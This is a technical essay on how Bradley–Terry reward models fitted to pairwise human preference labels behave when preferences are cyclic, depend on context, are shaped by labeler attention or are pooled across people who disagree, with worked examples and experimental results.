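For example, suppose the winning source produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the losing source produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B beats A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A wins 75% of their comparisons. The formula gives A a score of log 3, or 1.10, and B a score of 0, which matches this win rate because σ(1.10) is 75%. The same calculation works for every pair because the odds that one answer beats another always split into one factor for each answer.

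Conversely, if a set of win rates follows the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent sources would produce the same win rates. But the actual dataset may have come about differently, and its pairs may appear with different frequencies than those sources would produce.

Developers sometimes make the condition true by taking the preferred answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The fit is then consistent for the log ratio above, which describes the two models rather than anyone's judgment of a particular answer. If the strong model uses more bullet points, answers with bullet points will tend to score higher even if no reader likes them. By contrast, Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified when someone produces the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are then strongly dependent.

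### The cyclic part that the fit discards

When no scores fit perfectly, there is usually no formula for the limit, and a computer has to solve the wins-matching equations. But there is a simple approximation when all the win rates are close to 50%. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Substituting this into both sides of the wins-matching condition gives

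Σ_j w_ij [ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j)] = 0 for every item i.

These are the equations for weighted least squares. The limit is approximately the set of scores that minimizes

Σ w_ij [ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j)]².

Xing proves that the error of this approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log odds. If labelers see every pair equally often, an item's approximate score is its average log odds against all n items, counting its log odds against itself as 0.

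The approximation splits the log odds into two parts. The first consists of differences between scores, which the model can represent. The second is cyclic: its weighted sum at each item is zero, so it runs in loops without raising or lowering any item overall. Least squares keeps only the first part. Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced this split, called the Hodge decomposition, to statistical ranking in 2011.

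An example from Xing has the same structure as the one at the start of this section, but with win rates closer to 50%. With one choice of scale, the log odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, which correspond to win rates of 52%, 52% and 62%. The sum around the cycle is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. When the three pairs are sampled equally, least squares assigns a third of that sum, 0.167, to the cyclic part of each pair. This leaves A ahead of C by 0.267 and B ahead of C by 0.333. The exact maximum-likelihood limits are 0.265 and 0.329. B again ranks above A, even though A beats both B and C more than half the time.

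The decomposition also shows how much the misfit adds to the loss. If two coins have log odds x and y that are both close to zero, the KL divergence between them is about (x − y)²/8. The divergence that remains at the best scores is therefore about one eighth of the weighted average of the squared cyclic part. Here that is 0.167²/8, or 0.0035 per comparison. The loss from predicting a fair coin is 0.69 per flip, so a misfit can reverse a ranking while adding only about half a percent to the loss.

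Both approximations get worse as win rates move away from 50%. For the win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, least squares gives scores of 0.27, 0.60 and −0.87, while the true limits are 0.29, 0.44 and −0.73. The one-eighth rule gives an excess loss of 0.067, while the true value is 0.048. The rule can still be useful at moderate log odds. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where some log odds reached about 1.8, Xing found an excess loss of 0.0034 bits per vote, and the rule gives 0.0038.

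Least squares on the log odds fails if one answer always beats another, because the log odds are then infinite. Maximum likelihood often still has a finite solution. In the color example, all five people prefer red to green, but the fitted scores are finite and predict that red beats green 82% of the time.

### When there are no finite scores

Red's score stays finite because green sometimes beats blue and blue sometimes beats red, so a chain of wins leads from green back to red. This is Ford's condition from the first section, applied to the true win rates instead of a sample. If the condition fails, no finite scores minimize the loss, and collecting more comparisons from the same population cannot help.

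Butler and Whelan work out what the fit predicts in such cases. For any two items, there are three possibilities:

1. If chains of wins run in both directions between them, the gap in their scores is finite.
2. If a chain runs only from i to j, the fitted probability that i beats j is 1.
3. If there is no chain in either direction, the data say nothing about the pair, and any probability fits equally well.

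Comparisons whose outcomes have a fitted probability of 1 drop out of the calculation, and maximum likelihood estimation uses only the remaining comparisons to set the finite gaps between scores. For example, if an answer C never beats A or B, its score falls without limit, and the gap between A and B depends only on comparisons between those two.

Maximizing the likelihood step by step will keep lowering C's score until training stops. The final gap therefore reflects how long training ran rather than how strongly people dislike C. A penalty on squared scores makes the solution finite and unique, and with equal sampling the scores still give the Borda ranking. But the size of the gap then depends on the strength of the penalty.

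### A test with known scores

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated labels, for which they knew the scores the fit should converge to. They generated 16 random vectors and used them as both prompts and answers. A small neural network with fixed weights gave each answer a target score between −1 and 1 for each prompt. They drew winners and losers independently, as described above, so that the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores.

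They then made a second set of labels that no scores could fit. For each prompt, they chose up to 20 triangles of answers and shifted some of the wins around each triangle, so that the first answer won more often against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first. Each answer's total wins and each pair's number of comparisons stayed the same, so the best-fitting scores also stayed the same, by the wins-matching condition.

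Finally, they trained new networks on samples of each kind, using the same architecture as the network that produced the target scores. The table gives averages over five runs. The score error is the root-mean-square distance from the target scores, and the win-rate error is the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Score error, Bradley–Terry labels | Score error, cyclic labels | Win-rate error, Bradley–Terry labels | Win-rate error, cyclic labels |
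|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The scores approached the same target in both cases. The lower score error with cyclic labels in the last row is probably noise, given how much the five runs varied. The win-rate error was 3 to 4 points higher with cyclic labels at every sample size, and the difference did not shrink as the data grew.

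Even with Bradley–Terry labels, the last fourfold increase in data barely reduced the score error, which in theory should have roughly halved. This suggests that the training procedure, not the number of labels, had become the main limit.

The misspecification in this experiment is unusually mild, because Pukdee and colleagues designed the cycles to leave every answer's total wins unchanged. If they had instead given one answer extra wins against a single rival, the scores would still have converged, but to a different target.

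## Preferences that run in cycles or do not add up

Premise 1 of the argument from consistency is that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some set of scores. The best-known objection is that human preferences can be intransitive. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A, and no set of scores can express such a cycle. The model can also fail without a cycle, as the previous section showed.

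### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. How often A should beat C depends on how we define consistency.

| Condition | What it requires | A's win rate over C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | The majorities do not form a cycle | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C | At least 70% |
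| Additive log odds | The log odds of A over C are the sum of the other two | 84% |
| Consistency within each person | Every label comes from some ranking of the three answers | At least 40% |

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) defines weak and strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model requires additive log odds. This additivity implies strong stochastic transitivity, and therefore also the weak form.

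Requiring each person to be consistent still lets people disagree, and lets one person use different rankings on different days. Any ranking of A, B and C includes at least one and at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across any mix of rankings, those three win rates must add up to between 100% and 200%. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then C can beat A at most 60% of the time, so A must beat C at least 40% of the time.

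A person can meet this condition and still have majority choices that form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days. When a student proposes two places to meet, she always picks the closer one, so she follows a consistent ranking each day, but the ranking differs from day to day. Over the three days, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

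Another professor picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but no mix of rankings could produce these rates. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices around the cycle (alumni center over library, library over coffee shop, coffee shop over alumni center), so their rates can add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 90 + 90 + 30 = 210%.

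### A cycle that looks like indifference

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and labelers see the three pairs equally often. Each answer wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 20% with the other, so every Borda count is 50%. The fitted scores converge to the same value, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

A cycle of 55% or 99% majorities would give the same scores. With 30,000 comparisons, the estimated gaps between scores will usually be within 0.03 of zero, and more comparisons will bring them closer. The developers will grow more confident that people don't care which answer they get, although people have a strong preference in every pair.

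The average loss tends to 0.693 per comparison, the same as if the labelers had flipped coins. A model with a separate win rate for each pair would reach a loss of 0.500, and predicting the majority choice for each of the three pairs would match 80% of the labels.

The tie is defensible as long as sampling is equal, because nothing in the cycle favors one answer over the others, but the model's predicted win rates are wrong.

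### How the winner of every comparison can rank second

The previous section showed that a fit can get the order wrong even when the majorities are transitive. In a version of Xing's example with larger log odds, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A is the best answer in this example, and the win rates are uneven because labelers have limited attention.

Weak stochastic transitivity holds here, but the strong kind fails, since it would require A to beat C at least 88% of the time. The Borda counts are:

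- A: (60 + 60)/2 = 60%
- B: (40 + 88)/2 = 64%
- C: (40 + 12)/2 = 26%

If labelers see every pair equally often, the fitted scores therefore rank B first.

With three equally sampled pairs, B overtakes A whenever

p_BC − p_AC > 2p_AB − 1.

The right side is A's margin over B, here 20 percentage points. The left side is how much more often B beats C than A does, here 28 points. B's larger margin over C, a weak answer, makes up for its loss to A.

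Adding more weak answers makes larger reversals possible. Suppose there are ten answers and A beats each of the others 89% of the time. B usually loses to A but beats each of the remaining eight 99% of the time. B's average win rate is (11 + 8 × 99)/9 = 89.2%, compared with 89% for A, so B ranks above A.

### When the order is right anyway

If the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and labelers see every pair equally often, the fitted order agrees with the majority preference on every pair.

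To prove this, suppose that A beats B more than half the time, and let k be any other answer. Then A does at least as well against k as B does:

1. If B beats k at least half the time, strong transitivity applied to A, B and k gives p_Ak ≥ p_Bk.
2. If A beats k at least half the time and B does not, then p_Ak > p_Bk.
3. If k beats both of them more than half the time, strong transitivity applied to k, A and B says that k beats B at least as often as it beats A, so again p_Ak ≥ p_Bk.

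A also beats B in more than half of their direct comparisons. So A has the higher Borda count and, by the theorem in the previous section, the higher score.

Many plausible models satisfy the condition. Tversky points out that it holds whenever the win rate is any increasing function of the difference between two utilities. If A has a higher utility than B, and B has a higher utility than C, then the utility difference is largest between A and C, so A beats C at a higher rate than A beats B or B beats C. Developers who fit the logistic curve when labelers follow Thurstone's normal curve will therefore still get the right order if all pairs are sampled equally.

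The gaps between the scores may still be wrong. Suppose all labelers agree that A is best and C is worst, but each label has a 30% chance of being a mistake, for every pair. All three win rates are then 70%. The scores for A, B and C converge to 0.58, 0 and −0.58, which predict win rates of 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. The model puts A twice as far ahead of C as of B, although labelers choose A over each of them equally often.

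### Whether individual people have cyclic preferences

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* that the evidence consistently shows human preferences are "inherently intransitive". They cite early experiments by Kenneth May and Amos Tversky, but psychologists have since disputed how to interpret those experiments.

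May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) describe his experiment in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical spouses:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
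|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Candidate A is better than B on two of the three qualities, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. Anyone who chooses by counting qualities will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seventeen of the 62 students had this cycle of preferences, and none had the opposite cycle. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence.

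Each student made each choice only once, so some of the cycles may have been slips. If students had rankings and slipped equally often on every choice, we would expect at most 15% to produce this particular cycle, but 27% did. However, a student who ranked A first and C last, and was nearly indifferent between the two, could produce it about half the time. May's result suggests that some students had stable cyclic preferences, but near-indifference could also explain it.

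Tversky tested the same people repeatedly. He noted that earlier experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, and he designed choices to produce one. His five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He expected some people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles had similar chances, and the better chance when the chances were far apart.

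He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed to choose this way, and had them compare every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle, and the violations of transitivity were statistically significant for five by his test. One student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighboring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

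In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. Among the 15 students Tversky selected for the main test, 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected under weak stochastic transitivity. None of these students had noticed that their choices were cyclic, and a few emphatically denied that this was possible.

A sensible rule can produce cyclic preferences. Tversky describes an employer who hires the applicant with the higher IQ, unless the scores are within 3 points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. An applicant with an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience then beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 119 and none. But the applicant with 119 beats the one with 115. A labeler who picks the more accurate answer, or the clearer one when both seem about equally accurate, could also have cyclic preferences.

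Regenwetter and colleagues object that a cycle in one person's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever had a cyclic preference. Like the professor, the person may have had different rankings at different times. They also point out that Tversky's significance test used the wrong distribution. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations was significant.

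Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested whether some mix of rankings could have produced the data. For up to five options, this is equivalent to checking that the win rates around every triangle add up to between 100% and 200%. They found little evidence of cyclic preferences:

- Six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside these limits, but only one did so significantly, even though he had selected them for seeming intransitive.
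- Among 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, 12 fell outside the limits, four of them significantly. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce about that many.
- In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students compared every pair in three sets of five gambles 20 times. Only two of the 54 tests were significant, and both came from the same student.

This is good evidence that the older data can be explained without cyclic preferences, but weaker evidence that nobody has them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the ranking C > B > A the other half. They pick A over B 50% of the time, B over C 50% of the time and C over A every time. These rates add up to exactly 200%, so the person passes the test. Someone who has the ranking C > A > B half the time and B > C > A the other half would have the same rates, so this test could not tell the two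 people apart, however many choices they made.

Later experiments have found cycles mainly where researchers designed the options to produce them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) retested Tversky's gambles in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, using a method that allows for errors, and found few people whose preferences seemed intransitive. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, an experiment closer to May's, participants chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, and transitive models explained their choices better than intransitive ones.

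*Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018) reports cycles in preferences over specially constructed lotteries. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data in 2020 with a model that separates errors from true preferences. According to *Testing Transitivity*, he estimated that about 11% of the preference patterns cycled in one direction and 18% in the other, and found that the cycles were significant in four of the 11 triples of lotteries. Some people probably have cyclic preferences over some options, but these experiments don't show how common such preferences are when people compare chatbot answers.

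### What a cycle in pooled labels shows about individuals

Developers usually fit reward models to labels pooled from many people, and the pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority. This is the Condorcet paradox, known to voting theorists since the 18th century.

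An 80% cycle is harder to explain this way. If everyone had a ranking, the three win rates would sum to at most 200%, while cyclic preferences can raise the sum to 300%. Three rates of 80% sum to 240%, so at least 40% of people must have cyclic preferences. Random slips can't account for the excess because they pull win rates toward 50%. With slips, the underlying preferences would have to be even more cyclic than the labels.

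That calculation assumes that the same mix of people judges every pair. Suppose one group ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the first group sees only A against B, the second only B against C, and the third only C against A, the pooled labels will always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent. Developers can guard against this by assigning pairs to labelers at random.

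Pooled preferences can be free of cycles even when each individual's preferences are cyclic. If half of all people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences, every pooled win rate is 50%, and a Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled data perfectly.

Premise 1 is only about pooled preferences, so it fails whenever the pooled log odds don't add up, even if every person is consistent and the majorities are transitive. Xing tested whether the log odds add up in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log odds. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and an excess this large less than 1% of the time. No single triangle of models stood out, so the votes are evidence against additive log odds but don't establish a cycle among any particular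 models. Because the votes combine many prompts and voters, we also can't tell from them whether any one voter was inconsistent.

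## Judgments that depend on context

A label can depend on facts that the reward model never receives. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these facts hidden context. The labeler's identity is one example, and it matters whenever people disagree. But even one labeler with settled values may give different labels depending on

- the other answer in the pair, which affects what the labeler notices;
- the conditions of judging, such as the comparisons that came before, the time available and how carefully the labeler reads;
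- the instruction that the developers gave.

Ye and colleagues list independence from context as one of the Bradley–Terry model's unrealistic assumptions. Some kinds of hidden context make the model false, while others leave it exactly true but with scores that measure something the developers did not intend.

### The other answer in the pair

A reward model scores each answer separately, so an answer's score cannot depend on the answer it is compared with, but people's judgments sometimes depend on which options they are comparing. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw pictures of two legislative districts and chose the more compact one. They chose district A over B 100% of the time, A over C 70% of the time, and B over C 67% of the time.

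C should have a higher score than B because A did better against B than against C, but this conflicts with the fact that B usually beat C. If the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry scores converge to a compromise that predicts 85% for A over B, 85% for A over C and 52% for B over C.

Bower and Balzano suggest that people judge by whichever features stand out in a given pair. When district A is in the pair, the indentations in the outlines stand out. Districts B and C look alike in many ways, so people have to consider all the features. In their model, each feature has one fixed weight, but only the features that stand out in a pair count toward that pair's log odds. If developers know which features those are, they can fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression and then rank the items on all the features. This condition is hard to meet for chatbot answers, because nobody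 has a complete list of their features.

When labelers rank several answers at once, their judgment of one answer can also depend on the others. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked 60 people to choose between an Emerson microwave oven and a larger Panasonic, both at 35% off. The Panasonic got 43% of the choices. When another 60 people could also choose a still larger Panasonic at 10% off, the first Panasonic's share rose to 60% and the Emerson's fell from 57% to 27%.

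In an experiment on choices between ovens, adding an option increased another option's share, which could never happen if everyone had a fixed ranking of the ovens. The increase only just reached statistical significance, but it agrees with earlier experiments on other products. *Context-Dependent Preferences* models such effects by adding to each option's value a term for how it compares with the other options on offer, so the same option can have different values in different sets.

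### The comparisons that came before

Simonson and Tversky also showed that earlier choices affect later ones. They had two groups of students choose between computers that differed in memory and price. In the first few choices, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for one group and $0.50 for the other. Both groups then chose between the same computers, with extra memory at $2 per kilobyte. In the group that had seen expensive memory, 52% of choices went to the computer with more memory, compared with 18% in the other group.

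The computer with more memory is preferred in about 18% of comparisons in one group and 52% in the other, or log odds of -1.52 and 0.08. A model that gives each computer a single score allows only one gap between them, so it can't fit both groups. If half of the labels came from each group, the pooled win rate would be 35%, which is not the rate in either group.

The students may have reasonably inferred from the earlier prices whether $2 was a good deal. That explanation is less plausible for a second experiment, in which students chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. The earlier choices gave students no information about what a coupon was worth to them, yet those choices changed the share who later took the gift with more cash from 47% to 73%. In further experiments with computers and tires, a single earlier comparison produced an effect of similar size.

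These were classroom questionnaires about consumer goods, so the effect could be smaller or larger for people who label chatbot answers all day. Developers can shuffle the comparisons so that no pair always follows the same kind of answer. But the fitted scores will still depend on the mix of answers in the dataset, because labelers judge each answer against that mix.

### What the developers asked for

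Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and labelers compare an answer that complies with one that refuses. They choose the compliant answer 90% of the time when asked which is more helpful, and 10% of the time when asked which is less harmful. If developers pool equal numbers of both kinds of label, the two answers get equal scores. If 70% of the labels are about helpfulness, the compliant answer wins 66% of the time and scores 0.66 higher. The ranking therefore depends on how many labels of each kind the developers collected.

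Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of mixing in 2023 with HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic. Labelers had judged about half of its comparisons by helpfulness and honesty, and the rest by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested all three on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. They also measured how often each model agreed with labelers about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

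| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer that does what the user asked is often more helpful than a refusal, so the scores from the model trained on helpfulness were consistent with its labels. The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but scored the harmful answer higher almost seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The exact percentages are specific to the models and prompts of 2023. A larger model would still mix helpfulness and harmlessness, because it also has to give each answer a single score.

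Hidden context is easiest to remove when it comes from differences in the instructions given to labelers, since developers know which instruction they gave and can train a separate reward model for each. But as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, labelers may also interpret the same instruction differently, and the dataset will not record those differences.

### A model of limited attention

Labelers may also miss things. One answer might contain a subtle factual error that would decide the matter if they noticed it. Xing models this by writing the log odds that i beats j as

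ℓ_ij = d_ij + a_ij (v_i − v_j).

Here v_i is the considered value of answer i, the value a labeler would give it after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier a_ij is zero or positive and measures how strongly the difference in considered value affects the choice. The default d_ij is a tendency to choose i over j for other reasons, such as its format or position on the screen.

The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. In this theory, the attention multiplier is one divided by the cost of information, and the default is the log odds of choosing i on average, before the person sees the evidence in a particular case. Xing treats the formula as a plausible approximation motivated by the theory, not as a result proven for labels in general.

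If there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model holds, with scores r_i = a v_i. For example, considered values of 2, 1 and 0 with an attention multiplier of a = 0.5 give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Inattention then makes the labels noisier and shrinks the gaps between scores, but it preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps.

Unequal attention usually breaks additivity. With the same considered values, suppose the multiplier is 1 for A against B and for B against C, but 0.5 for A against C. All three log odds are then 1, but under the model the log odds for A against C should be 2, the sum of the other two. The three-answer reversal in the previous section is a more extreme case, in which the multiplier for B against C is ten times the one for A against C.

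Unequal attention can still produce additive log odds, so additivity is not evidence of equal attention. If the multipliers are 2 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 1.5 for A against C, the log odds are 2, 1 and 3. The first two sum to the third, and scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit all three exactly, even though the considered values are evenly spaced.

There is good evidence that some comparisons are harder than others even when the difference in value is the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the difficulty depends on the difference in value divided by the total difference across features. They give an example with three phone plans:

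| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Cost of 11.35 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| X′ | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

Someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would save $11.30 by choosing either X or X′ over Y. X has almost the same fee as Y and a lower price per gigabyte, so choosing between them is easy. Choosing X′ over Y means paying a $21.05 higher fee to save $32.35 on data. The ratio of value difference to total difference is 0.99 for X against Y and 0.21 for X′ against Y.

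Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between lotteries, between payments over time, and between goods with several features. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice if the problem had the hardest tradeoffs than if it had the easiest. If the same holds for text, labelers will be less sensitive when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer than when one answer is better in both respects.

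### A default that the scores fit perfectly

As mentioned earlier, a liking for a familiar format can leave the log odds additive. If attention is equal and the format adds b_i to the log odds of answer i, the default for a pair is b_i − b_j and the scores are

r_i = a v_i + b_i.

Premise 1 of the argument from consistency therefore holds, but if the designers want considered value, premise 4 is false.

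For example, suppose answer B has a considered value 1 higher than A, attention is 1, and A's format adds 1.5 to its log odds. A then beats B with log odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time, so the scores rank the worse answer first. The model fits the choices correctly, so no test of its fit can detect the problem.

Favoring the answer in a particular position on the screen is less harmful, because developers can randomize which answer appears on the left. Suppose labelers add 1 to the log odds of whatever is on the left. An answer with a true lead of 1 then wins 88% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, or 69% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 0.80. A true lead of 2 becomes 1.67. The leads shrink and are no longer exactly additive, but they keep their signs. If the developers record the positions, they can include the effect in the model and remove it. Randomizing does not help with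 a preference for a format, because the format stays with the answer.

### Why labels cannot separate value, attention and default

The 62% win rate in the example has other explanations:

| Explanation | Considered value of A minus B | Attention multiplier | Default toward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and labelers notice | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but labelers barely notice | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
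| A is worse, but has a familiar format | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each row gives log odds of 0.5. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. Setting each default to d_ij = ℓ_ij − a_ij (v_i − v_j) exactly reproduces any set of win rates strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the considered values and attention multipliers.

More labels cannot show which explanation is correct, because even unlimited labels would reveal only the win rates, and every explanation implies the same win rates. A larger reward model may predict the win rates better, but the ambiguity would remain even if they were known exactly. A prior can favor one explanation over another, but the labels will never change their relative odds, because all the explanations give the data the same likelihood.

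If there are no defaults and every multiplier is positive, the majority on each pair always favors the answer with the higher considered value. Developers could then recover the right order from the majorities, even where a Bradley–Terry fit reverses it. They still could not recover the sizes of the gaps, because any values in the right order fit the data with suitable multipliers. But the assumption of no defaults is strong, and developers cannot confirm it from labels alone.

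A 50% win rate is especially ambiguous. The two answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that labelers miss. The second possibility is more worrying for safety, because a fluent but subtly misleading answer could get the same score as an honest one.

Low attention also means developers need more labels, even when they know how low it is. Suppose they know that there is no default and that one of two answers is better by exactly 1, and they want to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, they need at least 4 labels if the attention multiplier is 1, and at least 325 if it is 0.1. The number of labels required grows roughly with the inverse square of the multiplier.

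### What response times add

Researchers need comparisons with a known true difference to measure sensitivity directly. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) showed 25 people a target line and then pairs of lines at different angles. They chose the line whose angle was closer to the target's, with no time limit, and earned money for correct choices. The two lines' angular distances from the target differed by 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees.

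Xing reanalyzed 31,854 of these choices. Each step of difference added 0.45 to the log odds of a correct choice for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a difference of one step, the least sensitive person therefore chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. If people who differ this much label different pairs, the attention multipliers in the pooled data will be unequal, even if each person attends equally to every pair.

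Choices were also faster when the difference was larger, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for a difference of three steps. Xing measured the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A single label carried 0.33 bits about which line was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Either line was equally likely to be the closer one, so a choice of the left line gave almost no information about whether the difference was large or small. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, only about 2% of the roughly 1.75 bits needed to know it exactly in this experiment.

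The experiment also provides evidence about defaults. For a given difference between the lines, each extra second spent looking at one line was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. People may look longer at what they are about to choose, but where they look also affects what they choose. In a second experiment with 20 people, Tavares and colleagues manipulated how long participants looked at each line. When the lines were equally good, shifting attention from the right line to the left raised the probability of choosing the left one by 14%.

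None of this shows how large these effects are when people label chatbot answers. Judging an angle takes about two seconds and has a correct answer, while comparing two long answers may take minutes and depends on what the reader values. As Xing acknowledges, the sixfold range could reflect differences in eyesight or effort as well as attention.

The differences between the lines were also in plain view, so this experiment did not test Xing's suggestion that response times could help separate a near-tie from a large difference that labelers fail to notice. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that suggestion. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, then chooses. In the 2026 paper's version, evidence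 accumulates at a rate equal to the difference in value, and the boundaries are at +1/2 and −1/2. If the labels are counted as +1/2 and −1/2, their average divided by the average response time equals that difference. The paper uses this to adapt a reward model to new people, and proves that labels alone are not always enough to do so.

Evidence can accumulate only from what a person perceives. If a labeler barely notices a large difference, evidence accumulates slowly, as it does when the difference is small, and the labels and response times look the same in both cases. In this model, response times can help distinguish a cautious labeler, who waits for more evidence, from a hasty one, but they cannot distinguish a large difference that the labeler barely notices from a small one.

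Response times also proved uninformative in practice when Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used them to estimate how strong each preference was. They trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. The workers also had to fill in ratings and justifications, which added to the recorded times and may explain this result. Agreement among the four people who labeled each pair was more useful, raising accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement comes from the labels themselves, so it has the same ambiguity, because four people who overlook the same error will agree.

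A more direct approach is to vary labelers' attention and see how the win rates change. Suppose developers have some labelers check the facts in both answers, and this doubles the attention multiplier without changing the default. In the earlier example, A's log odds would fall from 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and its win rate from 62% to 38%. Even a fall from 62% to 57% would suggest that B is better, because under these assumptions more attention can only move the win rate toward the answer with the higher considered value. The method fails if checking also changes the default, or if even careful labelers miss the error.

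## People who disagree

Developers usually pool labels from many people, so the labeler's identity is the kind of hidden context they can least avoid. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college, whose developers ask customers which answers are helpful. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority needs that information to afford college. Most labels therefore favor leaving it out, although including it would do more good in total.

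The labelers in this section have stable preferences and pay attention. Each labeler k has a utility u_k(i) for every answer i and follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, picking i over j with probability σ(u_k(i) − u_k(j)). The problems below come only from pooling their labels.

### An average of logistic curves

The pooled win rate is the average of σ(u_k(i) − u_k(j)) over people. It generally differs from σ of the average gap, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. If one person's gap is 0 and another's is 4, the first person picks answer i 50% of the time and the second picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 74%. A single person with the average gap of 2 would pick it 88% of the time.

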